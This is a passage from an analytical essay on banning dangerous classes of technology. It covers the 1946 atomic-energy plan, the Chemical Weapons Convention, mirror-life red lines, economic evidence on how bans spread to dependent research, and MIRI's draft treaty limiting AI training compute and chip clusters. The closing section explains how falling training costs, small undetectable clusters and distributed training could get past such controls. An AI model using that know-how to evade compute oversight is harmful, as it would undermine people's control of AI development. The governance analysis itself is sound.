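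The line could move either way, and the consultants wanted a deliberate effort to keep the free field broad. One reason to expect more activities to become dangerous than safe is that the free field consisted of things nobody knew how to turn into bombs, and research often finds ways to do what nobody could do before. Research could also widen the free field by improving detection, but only if the authority chose to give up some of its control.

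### Why the plan failed

The boundary changed in the three months before the plan reached the United Nations, though disagreement about it did not defeat the plan. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, which he did on 14 June 1946. Baruch thought the public overestimated denaturing. Partly because of scientific doubts about it, his version tightened the boundary by putting every phase of atomic energy under some form of control by the authority, with licences and inspections for national activities. But he loosened the rules on mining after advisers and mining executives objected to international ownership. The authority would have "dominion" over uranium and could regulate mines without owning them.

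Baruch also wanted to fix punishments in advance and to stop the great powers from vetoing them in the Security Council. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and rejected the proposed inspections as incompatible with national sovereignty. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors before the United States gave up its bombs, and it was working hard to build its own. It tested one in 1949, and the negotiations ended that November.

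Wu concludes that denaturing never became a major issue in the talks, partly because the Soviet Union opposed more basic features of the plan. The failure is therefore evidence of how hard it is to create a world authority, but not of whether an existing one could maintain a boundary. The later history of plutonium is more useful on that question.

### Defining the class by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, relies on the kind of rule that the consultants rejected. Under the treaty text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, toxic chemicals count as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. German troops used chlorine as a weapon in 1915, and waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water. A waterworks can legally keep a tank of chlorine, but the same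 tank is a chemical weapon if an army intends to release it on a town.

The reference to quantities makes intentions easier to judge. If a factory's owners say it makes ink, but they buy ten times as much of a mustard-gas ingredient as the ink requires, inspectors can ask about the excess without having to know what the owners intend.

A purpose test also works well for new inventions. A new nerve agent is banned as soon as someone makes it for use as a weapon. If the treaty banned only listed substances, chemists could design a poison that wasn't on the list, as they do with recreational drugs to get around drug laws.

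The convention's lists, called schedules, mainly determine how strictly governments and inspectors control a chemical. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for students, Schedule 1 covers toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful purpose that people developed or used primarily as weapons. Sarin is one of them. The other two schedules cover chemicals with more civilian uses. Phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War, is on Schedule 3, the least restrictive, because manufacturers need large amounts of it to make plastics.

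The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban is narrow, but its reporting rules extend well into ordinary industry. According to the United Nations, members declare relevant production and open industrial sites to inspectors. A member can also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the OPCW investigates alleged attacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006) require American firms to report certain activities, including some that involve organic chemicals not listed in the convention's schedules.

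Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can add chemicals to its schedules without widening the ban. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, members added Novichoks to Schedule 1, and the United States amended its regulations to match (Visual Compliance, *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations*, 2021). The addition imposed stricter controls on Novichoks, but using them as weapons was already illegal.

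There is less evidence about what the treaty costs industry. Each year the US government must certify to Congress whether the limits on Schedule 1 chemicals are significantly harming legitimate firms, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Impact of Chemical Weapons Convention Under Review*. The Bureau of Industry and Security invites comments to inform this, and in 2019 it also asked how proposed additions to Schedule 1 would affect business. This is a sensible safeguard against the restrictions spreading, because officials have to look for harm every year. But inviting comments doesn't measure the harm, and these inquiries concern the chemicals industry needs least, leaving out what other firms spend on paperwork and inspections. The chemical industry has grown a great deal since 1997, so the treaty didn't cause general stagnation, though it may have imposed smaller costs.

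A purpose test is weak because people can misuse what they lawfully own. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing dozens of people. Everyone still knew the attack was illegal, but the boundary did not prevent it. No change to the schedules would have prevented it either, because banning chlorine would mean giving up much of modern industry and sanitation.

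Current nuclear rules also draw the boundary by purpose. Nuclear Policy 101 points out that countries may enrich uranium and separate plutonium under inspection, an arrangement the consultants thought could never be secure. A country with separated plutonium and a finished bomb design might make a bomb within days or even hours, so inspectors who discover a change of purpose may have almost no time to act.

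### Stopping at a physical step

Proposals to prevent mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, base the boundary on the handedness of an organism's molecules. Natural life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and uses right-handed sugars, and a mirror cell would reverse both. Mirror bacteria might escape immune systems as well as the viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warns that most antibiotics would not work on them.

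In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in containment, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The World Health Organization's concern is with self-replicating organisms, not individual mirror molecules, which break down slowly in the body and so could make long-lasting drugs. United Nations University, summarizing a brief by the UN's scientific advisers, calls the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high.

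An organism is a good place for a boundary in several respects. WHO explains that mirror life can't evolve from existing life, because evolution proceeds in small steps and could not reverse all of an organism's molecules at once, so there should be no natural borderline cases. A ban would also give up little. The main suggested use for mirror bacteria is to manufacture mirror molecules, and WHO thinks chemists could make enough of them without bacteria. No existing industry would have to close, since nobody has made a mirror organism. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) suggests that scientists might be able to make one in ten to thirty years.

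An authority that waited for the first living mirror cell might be too late to contain it. Scientists have therefore looked for an earlier place to stop, and a leading candidate is the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes assemble a cell's proteins, so a mirror version could produce the many proteins a mirror cell would need. Participants in a National Academies workshop suggested that it might also offer a route to self-replication in a PURE system, a mixture of purified parts that makes proteins outside a cell. WHO reports that some scientists regard the mirror ribosome as a red line.

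Others are reluctant to stop there because the same ribosome could be a convenient way to make mirror proteins for medicine. University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’* describes a meeting of 125 people, including biosafety officers, scientists and congressional staff. Some people find mirror ribosomes, or even whole mirror organisms, attractive for manufacturing and medicine, while others would forbid them. The disagreement extends to more basic research. *Mirror Life* (2025) lists a *Nature* commentary in which Ting Zhu, a leading maker of mirror molecules, considered whether work on mirror-image molecular biology should stop.

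The *Science* paper also recommended forbidding research "with the goal of creating mirror bacteria". Because this rule depends on the researcher's purpose, it doesn't tell a chemist who wants to make drugs when to stop. Issues in Science and Technology's *Reconsidering “Mirror Life”* (2025) introduces a response by John Evans and four other scholars, who want a "clear, practicable line" that can be applied to earlier research and outline a series of decision points. Participants in the National Academies workshop similarly wanted unambiguous technical milestones at which work would pause while people weighed the evidence. Under such a scheme, research might pause at a mirror ribosome but would not necessarily end there.

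Scientists also have some disagreement about how dangerous mirror cells would be. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports that a scientist named Perrin thought the original warning neglected the immune system's capacity to respond and the many drugs that might help. WHO accepts that a few existing antibiotics could work and that people could probably develop new drugs and vaccines, but it replies that manufacturing and distributing them in time would be very hard, and that protecting every vulnerable species would probably be impossible. The participants at the National Academies also noted a lack of evidence about how mirror cells would fare in natural environments, so Perrin's objection is still a reason to keep the boundary open to revision.

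Even if the boundary stays at the organism, permitted research will bring people closer to crossing it. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, describes experts' worries about combining two fields, one that makes mirror molecules and another that tries to build an ordinary living cell from scratch. Neither field is creating mirror life, but someone could use the cell-building methods to assemble mirror molecules into a living cell. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisers noted that laboratories had already made enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material, and that further progress could allow more people to create mirror life.

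Synthetic cells are also hard to divide into categories. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, describes a continuum from chemical mixtures that can't replicate to entities with a genome. Rules that apply only to "organisms" fit this continuum badly, and Tucholski favours assessing a system by what it can do, what people intend to do with it and where they will use it. This would catch more of the dangerous cases, but researchers would find it harder to know in advance whether they needed permission.

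The first restrictions vary in breadth. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders won't pay for work aimed at creating mirror life, and that some also want their other synthetic biology projects to avoid enabling it. The main British research funder instead listed mirror biology as a whole among topics with a "potential misuse risk". The listing draws attention to the whole field, including the molecules that WHO considers of little concern, but doesn't prohibit anything. Gérard Escher, a science adviser quoted in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), prefers clear, narrow red lines to sweeping frameworks that try to anticipate every danger. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has convened a group to recommend guardrails that would prevent mirror life but still allow beneficial mirror biology.

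### Which boundaries last

A boundary is most likely to last if it depends on what something is or what people intend to do with it, rather than on how hard it is to misuse. A self-replicating cell made of mirror molecules will still be one in fifty years, and a gas that an army makes to kill people will still be a weapon, even if inspectors have trouble proving it. But how hard it is to turn reactor fuel into a bomb depends on the skill of weapons designers and the size of enrichment plants, and both can change within a decade. Denatured plutonium ended up misclassified for this reason, although the material itself had not changed.

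Most authorities would still need a safety margin around the lasting boundary, because it is too late to intervene once someone has finished a mirror cell or a bomb. The margin consists of the steps that would bring someone too close, so it depends on how difficult the remaining steps are. It will need revision, usually outwards as those steps get easier. The law should therefore keep the boundary and the margin separate, roughly as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with its fixed definition and changeable schedules. A world authority's charter could define mirror organisms permanently and let experts revise a separate list of restricted steps, with an expiry date for each entry.

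The necessary margin depends mostly on how much harm a single violation could do. The world can keep chlorine legal because a chlorine attack ends when the gas disperses. Mirror bacteria might keep spreading, so an authority would have reason to stop people several steps before they could make them. At present it could probably do so with little harm to legitimate work. If it prohibited mirror ribosomes, drug makers would lose one way of producing mirror proteins but could still use chemical synthesis. If it also had to restrict the construction of ordinary synthetic cells, the ban would affect researchers who have no interest in mirror life and no obvious substitute for their work.

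## How much other progress depends on a banned capability?

A ban prevents little other progress if nothing else needs the banned capability, but a great deal if many later inventions do. Bostrom allows for such connections in a revised version of his urn, in which the balls represent possible inventions. Elastic bands join some of the balls, so drawing one out pulls others with it. The urn is also long and narrow, because some technologies have to come before others. A society is unlikely to fly jet planes while it still uses flint axes.

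A ban can hold back harmless technology in two ways. First, it may block later technologies that depend on the banned one. If an authority had banned transistors in 1950, nobody could have made microprocessors or mobile phones. Second, work on related technologies can make the banned one easier to develop, so an authority may have to restrict that work too. To prevent mirror bacteria, for example, it might have to stop people from developing ordinary synthetic cells.

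Bostrom doesn't estimate how many balls the bands connect, or how tightly. Economists who study innovation have tried to measure something similar.

### Growth by recombining ideas

Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) treats invention as combining existing ideas, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to get new ones. Thomas Edison tried thousands of materials before he found one that worked as a filament in his electric lamp. Once the lamp existed, other inventors could combine it with their own ideas to make headlights and desk lamps.

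The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through a simple numerical version of Weitzman's model. A society starts with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of pairs are useful, testing them all yields 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 11,026 pairs, and the 6,076 untested ones yield another 61 ideas. Growth looks unremarkable for several rounds and then explodes, with 1.6 million untested pairs in the fifth round and 153 million in the sixth. If each test cost $1 million, the whole American GDP of 2020 would pay for only 21 million of them. Weitzman's main conclusion is that growth from then on depends on how many ideas people can afford to test, because they will never run out of ideas.

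The same arithmetic suggests that a class ban would redirect research but hardly slow it, which is encouraging for anyone who favours such bans. Suppose an authority bans ten of the original 100 ideas, along with everything people would have made from them. The number of pairs falls by 19%, to 4,005, but this delays the explosion by less than one round. After that, researchers have more permitted pairs than they can test, so they can move money from forbidden pairs to permitted ones.

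This result assumes that all ideas are equally good ingredients. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones lets recipes, which are combinations of ingredients, differ in quality, and progress means finding a recipe better than the best one so far. If quality follows a standard normal distribution, better recipes quickly become rare. About one in six beats a quality of one, but fewer than one in three million beats a quality of five. Progress continues because the number of possible recipes doubles with each added ingredient. With 266 ingredients there are about 10^80 recipes, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Banning one ingredient would eliminate half of them but lower the expected quality of the best recipe by well under 1%, provided that people could find the best one and that the banned ingredient was no better than the others.

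That proviso may not hold for dangerous technologies. Some are dangerous because they are powerful, and a powerful technology is likely to be useful in many recipes. So it matters which capability the authority bans, and a model in which all ingredients are alike can't account for differences between capabilities.

### What patents show about dependence

Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, measured connections between real technologies. They used 1.8 million American patents filed between 1975 and 2004, sorted into 36 broad fields and 484 narrower classes. Patents cite earlier patents that they build on, so the economists could calculate how often each field cited every other field, and after how many years. From these older citation rates they predicted how much each field would patent after 1994:

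P̂(j, t) = Σₖ Σₐ c(j, k, a) × P(k, t − a)

Here P(k, t − a) is the number of patents in another field k in year t − a. The rate c(j, k, a) is how often field j had previously cited a patent from field k that was a years old, where a runs from one to ten. The main test leaves out a field's citations to itself, because a field might grow for its own reasons, such as extra government money.

The predictions explained about 55% of the variation in patenting levels from 1995 to 2004, partly because large fields tend to stay large. After the economists removed each field's usual size and the trends common to all fields, the predictions explained 14% of the remaining variation. In this stricter test, a 10% increase in a broad field's predicted patenting went with an increase of about 8.5% in its actual patenting. For the narrower classes, the increase was 3–4%.

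Before 1995, patents on nuclear and X-ray technology drew about a quarter of their outside inputs from electrical measurement and testing. Patents on chemical coatings drew a similar share from a miscellaneous group of chemical technologies. That group grew much faster than electrical measurement between 1985 and 1994, and over the following decade coatings grew twice as much as nuclear and X-ray technology.

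If a ban had stopped all new work on electrical measurement, predicted patenting in nuclear and X-ray technology would have fallen by a quarter. The estimate for broad fields implies that actual patenting would have fallen by about a fifth. This is only a rough guide, because the economists never observed such a large change. In their model, a field that loses an input loses roughly the share that input supplied, and fields further along lose a share of that share, so the damage shrinks at each step.

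Most fields rely heavily on a few others. Acemoglu and colleagues found that patenting in a class was robustly linked to earlier patenting in the ten classes it cited most, and more weakly linked to earlier patenting in other classes. Famous technologies are not necessarily central to this citation network. Drugs are at its edge, while electrical devices and materials processing are nearer the middle, so banning a type of drug would probably hold back less invention in other fields than banning a basic way of processing materials.

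A citation doesn't show whether the inventor needed the earlier work. A patent that cites five predecessors may depend on all of them or on none. If most inventions need every earlier technology they draw on, the damage from a ban can grow rather than fade with each step away from the banned technology.

### A worked example

The following illustration, which uses invented numbers, shows how much this matters. Technology advances in generations. People can reach each new capability by any of m independent routes, each of which needs its own k capabilities from the previous generation. The authority directly bans a fraction f of the capabilities in every generation. Let q be the blocked share of the previous generation, including both banned capabilities and harmless ones that people can't reach because of a ban.

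A route works only if all its ingredients are available, which has probability (1 − q)^k. It therefore fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k, and all m routes fail with probability [1 − (1 − q)^k]^m. The blocked share of the next generation is

q′ = f + (1 − f)[1 − (1 − q)^k]^m

The table uses three ingredients per route, a direct ban on 1% of each generation, and a starting blocked share of 1%.

| Generations later | Blocked share, one route | Blocked share, two routes |
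|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 1.09% |
| 2 | 12.2% | 1.10% |
| 3 | 33.1% | 1.11% |
| 4 | 70.4% | 1.11% |

If each capability can be reached by only one route, banning 1% of capabilities blocks most of technology within four generations, and nearly everything blocked by then is harmless. This is close to the world Ellul described, in which technique is a single whole. If each capability has two routes, a harmless one is out of reach only when both are blocked, which at first happens to fewer than one in a thousand.

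A second route isn't enough if the ban is too broad. When f is 3%, the blocked share settles at about 5%, but when f is above roughly 3.3%, the share keeps rising until it reaches 100%. At 4%, it is still only 14% after ten generations but reaches 93% after sixteen, so officials who reviewed the policy after ten generations might reasonably conclude that its side effects were mild.

The threshold is about 10% with three routes. With two routes and five ingredients each, it is only 1.1%. So if technologies need more ingredients as they become more complex, an unchanged ban that was once safe could start a cascade. A large temporary ban could also start a cascade. In the two-route case with f at 1%, technology recovers from a shock that blocks 10% of one generation, but not from one that blocks 15%.

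It also matters whether the authority keeps banning new capabilities. Suppose it bans 1% of one generation and nothing afterwards. If there is only one route to each capability, 56% of capabilities are out of reach four generations later. If there are two, the blocked share falls below 0.1% in the next generation and soon vanishes.

The example leaves out several things that would change these results:

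- **Bans don't fall at random.** An authority would mostly choose weapons, and few inventions need a finished weapon as an ingredient. If Freitas and Merkle are right that factories can do without machines that copy themselves in the wild, banning those machines blocks almost nothing else. A ban on a widely used tool could block far more than the formula predicts.
- **Routes often share ingredients.** Two methods of making a drug may need the same computer chips. If the chips become unavailable, both methods fail together, and the second provides no protection.
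- **Inventors aren't limited to the latest generation.** They can return to older technologies that remain legal, or make do with an inferior substitute. This makes a complete cascade much less likely.
- **The number of routes can change.** When one route closes, people have a reason to look for another.

Real restrictions on research give some idea of how readily people find those other routes.

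### American stem-cell research after 2001

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the more than 200 types of cell in the body. James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, and many people objected because obtaining them meant destroying embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal grants for research on cell lines that already existed, but not for creating or studying new ones. Private and state funding remained legal. The policy was much weaker than a ban, but mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, which made them less useful for therapy.

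In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated the policy's effect on later research. They counted how many papers by American and by foreign authors cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells each year. Other countries were catching up with the United States in many sciences, so a simple before-and-after comparison could have been misleading. They therefore made the same count for 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that was also discovered in 1998 and that the policy didn't affect. They used the changing balance between American and foreign authors in that field to estimate what would have happened in stem-cell research without the policy.

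American output was 51% below this benchmark in 2001, 59% below it in 2002–2003 and 29% below it in 2004–2007. By 2007, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Much of the 2001 drop came too early for the August announcement to explain it. Furman and colleagues attribute it to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when officials put new grant proposals on hold. Researchers may therefore avoid a field because they expect a restriction, even before they know what it will cover.

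Scientists who had other sources of money recovered best. Output from the top 25 American universities fell by about a third on average, but recovered almost completely after 2003. At other American institutions it fell by 46% and recovered only partly. Harvard opened a stem-cell institute in 2004. By 2006 the institute had received about $50 million from donors, and it kept its embryonic work physically separate from anything the government funded. Foreign partners also helped. The number of papers co-written by American and foreign authors fell in 2001 but then returned to the expected level. State governments contributed little to the early recovery because the first state grants came only in December 2005.

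The damage may have spread to neighbouring research. The American share of papers building on work with adult or animal stem cells, which the policy did not restrict, fell modestly from 2003. Many laboratories used several kinds of stem cell, so restrictions on one kind might have disrupted work on the others. The American share was also falling in unrelated fields by the later years, so the policy may not explain all of the decline. However, some scientists probably moved from restricted to unrestricted stem cells, which would have hidden part of any damage.

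### Secret inventions in the Second World War

Secrecy is a better guide than the stem-cell policy to what happens when other inventors can't build on a technology at all, because the stem-cell policy left scientists free to read and use each other's results. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), the economist Daniel Gross studied more than 11,000 American patent applications, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic materials, that the government ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. In the ten most affected patent classes, more than half of new applications were secret at the height of the war. Inventors who disclosed their work risked two years in jail and the loss of their patent rights. The government lifted most of the orders in 1945.

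Gross found 8,475 of these applications in the archives and compared them with about 20,000 that officials had considered for secrecy but did not restrict. If patents of military interest simply went out of date after the war, later inventors should have made equally little use of both groups.

In Gross's study, patents that stayed secret for longer were less likely to be cited by later patents, and the missing citations were mostly from other inventors rather than the original firm. According to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), which quotes an earlier draft of the study, secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940, which had usually spent much longer under secrecy. Firms that received many secrecy orders also moved their research into other fields, and this shift lasted until at least 1960, fifteen years after most of the orders ended. Gross suggests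 that the policy may have "wiped out a full generation of follow-on invention".

Radar and nuclear fission kept advancing after the war despite wartime patent secrecy, and the use of new words from secret patents, including "radar" and "penicillin", jumped in 1945. The inventions lost to secrecy were ones that particular outsiders would have made if they had known about the work sooner. Firms without government research contracts accounted for most of the decline in invention, and large firms were affected less than small ones. A world authority that confined sensitive research to approved laboratories might produce the same pattern, with steady progress inside the laboratories and fewer contributions from everyone else.

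Firms that moved to other fields presumably invented something there, as Weitzman's model would predict. Nobody has shown whether those inventions were as valuable as the ones the firms would otherwise have made.

### The break in international science after 1914

The First World War cut scientists in the Allied countries off from research in Germany, Austria-Hungary and their partners, and vice versa. Foreign journals arrived late or not at all, and organisers cancelled conferences. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926, according to a summary of the research published by LSE.

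Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, combined lists of the world's university scientists with the contents of 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. After 1914, the share of citations going to recent research from the opposing camp fell by about 85%, relative to citations of research from home. Scientists more likely hadn't seen the new enemy papers than refused to cite them, because they went on citing the enemy's prewar papers about as much as before.

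To find out whether this harmed scientists' work, the economists compared scientists in the same country who had relied on research from different countries. American biochemists had relied on leading research from Germany, while American biologists had relied mostly on leading work from home. After 1914 the biochemists published about 30% fewer papers in leading journals, relative to the biologists. The result held when the economists left out chemists, who did the most weapons work, and when they adjusted for how intense the war was in each country.

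The harm also reached technology. Scientists who had lost access to foreign research introduced fewer new terms that later turned up in patents. (One successful term from the period was "magnetron", the name of a device used in radar, which appears 9,638 times in later American patents.)

Iaria and colleagues found that a small amount of outstanding work mattered most. Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research lost at least twice as much as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%, and the most productive scientists also lost the most. This fits the patent evidence that each field depends mainly on a few others. It also means that the number of papers or patents in a banned class is a poor measure of what other researchers would lose, since a narrow ban could greatly hinder other research if it covered a few exceptional results.

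### Recovery when no country is outside the ban

American stem-cell research recovered within about six years, largely because private donors and foreign laboratories weren't bound by the policy. A worldwide ban would bind both. The American universities that couldn't raise private money are therefore a better guide to its effects than Harvard, which could, though even they could still read the results of stem-cell research done elsewhere.

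The wartime disruption to science was also easier to reverse than a world ban would be. German and American biochemists kept working while they were apart, so when the boycott ended, each group could learn what the other had discovered. LSE's summary reports that the two camps' papers became more alike in subject again during the 1920s. If every country had stopped the same research from 1914 to 1926, scientists would have had to resume where they left off, and a longer ban would have left more discoveries unmade.

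People could still look for permitted substitutes, and they might look harder if nobody anywhere could use the original. Stem cells are a good example. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. The following year his laboratory and Thomson's did the same with human cells, without using embryos. Laboratories can now use these reprogrammed cells for much of the work that once required embryonic ones.

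But the new route depended partly on the old one. Yamanaka's team chose which genes to try partly from research on mouse embryonic stem cells, and they grew the human cells using methods developed for human embryonic ones. A worldwide ban on human embryonic cells in 1998 would probably have delayed the substitute, and a ban that also covered mouse embryonic cells might have prevented it for a long time. An authority that bans a capability should therefore be especially reluctant to ban related research that could produce a substitute.

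None of the three restrictions caused a general slowdown in invention. The measured losses, roughly 30–60% in the stem-cell and wartime studies, were in research that directly used what the restriction removed. These results are much closer to the two-route case than to the one-route case. They are weaker evidence about a world ban, because in all three cases the restricted work could continue somewhere, and none of the studies followed the effects through many generations of technology. In the worked example, a ban of 4% can look harmless for ten generations, so a study covering ten or twenty years might miss the beginning of a cascade.

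### Mapping technology in advance

An authority could avoid such a cascade more easily if it knew beforehand which technologies depend on each other. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games that show which inventions lead to which. He objects that Bostrom's urn makes invention look almost random. If researchers could see where the black balls were, he argues, they could leave them in the urn, and society would have less need for mass surveillance.

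Ćirković's analogy is a broken car. Someone who knows nothing about engines might despair at the tens of thousands of parts, any of which could have failed. A mechanic doesn't know every part either, but has a good mental picture of which groups of parts do what. Ćirković thinks a similarly simplified picture of technology would be enough. He also thinks technology is easier to map than abstract science or art, because engineers develop it in steps they can explain, usually starting from something that already exists. For technologies that don't exist yet, he points to exploratory engineering, the study of what known physics would allow people to build, such as Drexler's work on nanotechnology.

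The obvious objection to mapping possible technologies is that there are too many of them. The American patent system has more than 150,000 subclasses of technology, which could form about 10^45,000 combinations according to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. Ćirković also acknowledges that a technology nobody has predicted probably has only weak and indirect links to existing knowledge, and a map would be most likely to miss those links. He replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte said nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, and Orville Wright said no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković concludes that sceptics have the burden of proving that a map is impossible.

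I don't find this reply convincing, since people have also been wrong about many things they expected to be possible. The car analogy is also imperfect, because a mechanic can learn from thousands of finished cars built to known designs. Most of the technology tree doesn't exist yet, so we almost certainly can't map it completely.

An authority could realistically make only a rough, near-term forecast of which fields a ban would be likely to harm. It could use citations between fields, because Acemoglu and colleagues found that their pattern changed slowly, with a correlation above 0.9 between one decade and the next and above 0.8 over twenty years. But upstream patenting explained just 14% of the variation within fields, and it predicted how many patents people would file, not what they would invent.

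The map itself might also be dangerous, since its makers would face the same dilemma as Bostrom's fictional Szilard. If they kept the most dangerous parts secret, outside scientists couldn't check whether a safer route existed.

Mapping which technologies depend on a capability is less risky than mapping dangers, and it would be more useful to an authority that already knows what it wants to ban. An authority that wanted to ban mirror ribosomes could ask drug makers which planned medicines need them, and whether the alternative, chemical synthesis, relies on the same supplies or knowledge. The answers would cover only a generation or two of technology, so the authority would have to keep asking. It would also need to treat the answers with some caution, because companies have an incentive to exaggerate their need for whatever it proposes to ban.

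## Would a ban on superintelligence have to keep widening?

Superintelligence is hard to ban as a class because AI developers need less computing power each year to train a model of a given ability. A limit on computing power that stops a dangerous project today might not stop the same project in five years unless regulators keep lowering it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organization that studies the risks of advanced AI, has produced an unusually detailed plan for such a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. The coalition would be a world authority for AI, though not a world government. The ban would last until people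 knew how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors can't apply that test to a model before it is trained, and applying it afterwards might be too late. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, so they limit computation instead. The authority would assume that anyone who exceeded the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. Like the 1946 plan for atomic energy, the draft forbids an activity whatever its purpose.

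### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs while it adjusts a model.

| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers submit their code and data beforehand and use only approved techniques; American and Chinese inspectors must both agree |
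| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Developers had already trained models with more computation than the 10^24 FLOP limit allows. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Anyone can download many of these models, so governments couldn't stop people from using them. The stricter limit on further training is meant to stop people from making them much more capable.

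A separate limit applies to chips and is measured in H100s, which Nvidia makes for AI data centres. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have 120 days to place it in a site open to inspectors. They would still own the chips and could use them remotely. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, and estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

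The chip limit makes the training limits enforceable. If 16 H100s run at half their top speed, in a number format that trades precision for speed, they perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second:

- 10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week.
- 10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years.

A group with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the monitoring limit in a week, but would need to run its chips for two years to reach the ban's limit. Two years is long enough to discourage most people, and it gives a whistleblower plenty of time to report the group.

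### How cheaper training weakens the limits

This protection would not last if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year, as people find better algorithms. At that rate, a task that takes C operations now would take C ÷ 3^t operations after t years. The number of operations would fall a hundredfold when 3^t = 100, so t = ln 100 ÷ ln 3, or about 4.2 years.

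| Years from now | FLOP for what takes 10^24 today | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2 years | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 12 weeks | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days | 0.07 |

After 4.2 years, a small cluster could match today's forbidden training run in a week, and the developers wouldn't even have to report it.

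The authority could respond by lowering the limits. To keep the task at two years on unmonitored hardware, it would have to cut the chip limit from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. By MIRI's comparison, an ordinary PC would exceed the limit after roughly three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues mention that the authority might need to lower the limit to eight H100s, but that cut would offset less than eight months of progress at this rate.

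Lower limits are also harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 AI chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. So the authority would have trouble enforcing a falling limit well before it was low enough to cover home computers. Scher and colleagues also doubt whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think doing so would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

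The threefold rate is an average, and progress can come in jumps. Ho estimates that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another jump of that size would shorten the two-year task to about 100 days, perhaps with little warning. A completely different approach to AI might not need many chips.

However, nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, and none of these figures measures it. If it needed 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, then at the average rate more than eight years would pass before anyone could train it with 10^24 FLOP, and another four before anyone could train it below the monitoring limit. The MIRI limits include a safety margin of unknown size.

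### Banning research to keep the chip limit fixed

Scher and colleagues want to stop the computation requirement from falling, so they would restrict four kinds of research:

- **Better training methods** for general-purpose AI, if they would bring it much closer to superintelligence or make it much cheaper to develop.
- **Distributed training**, which spreads a training run over many sites. If a hundred groups could combine their 16-chip clusters efficiently, they could perform 10^24 operations in a week.
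- **Better ways of manufacturing AI chips**, which might allow someone to build a supply chain that inspectors don't know about.
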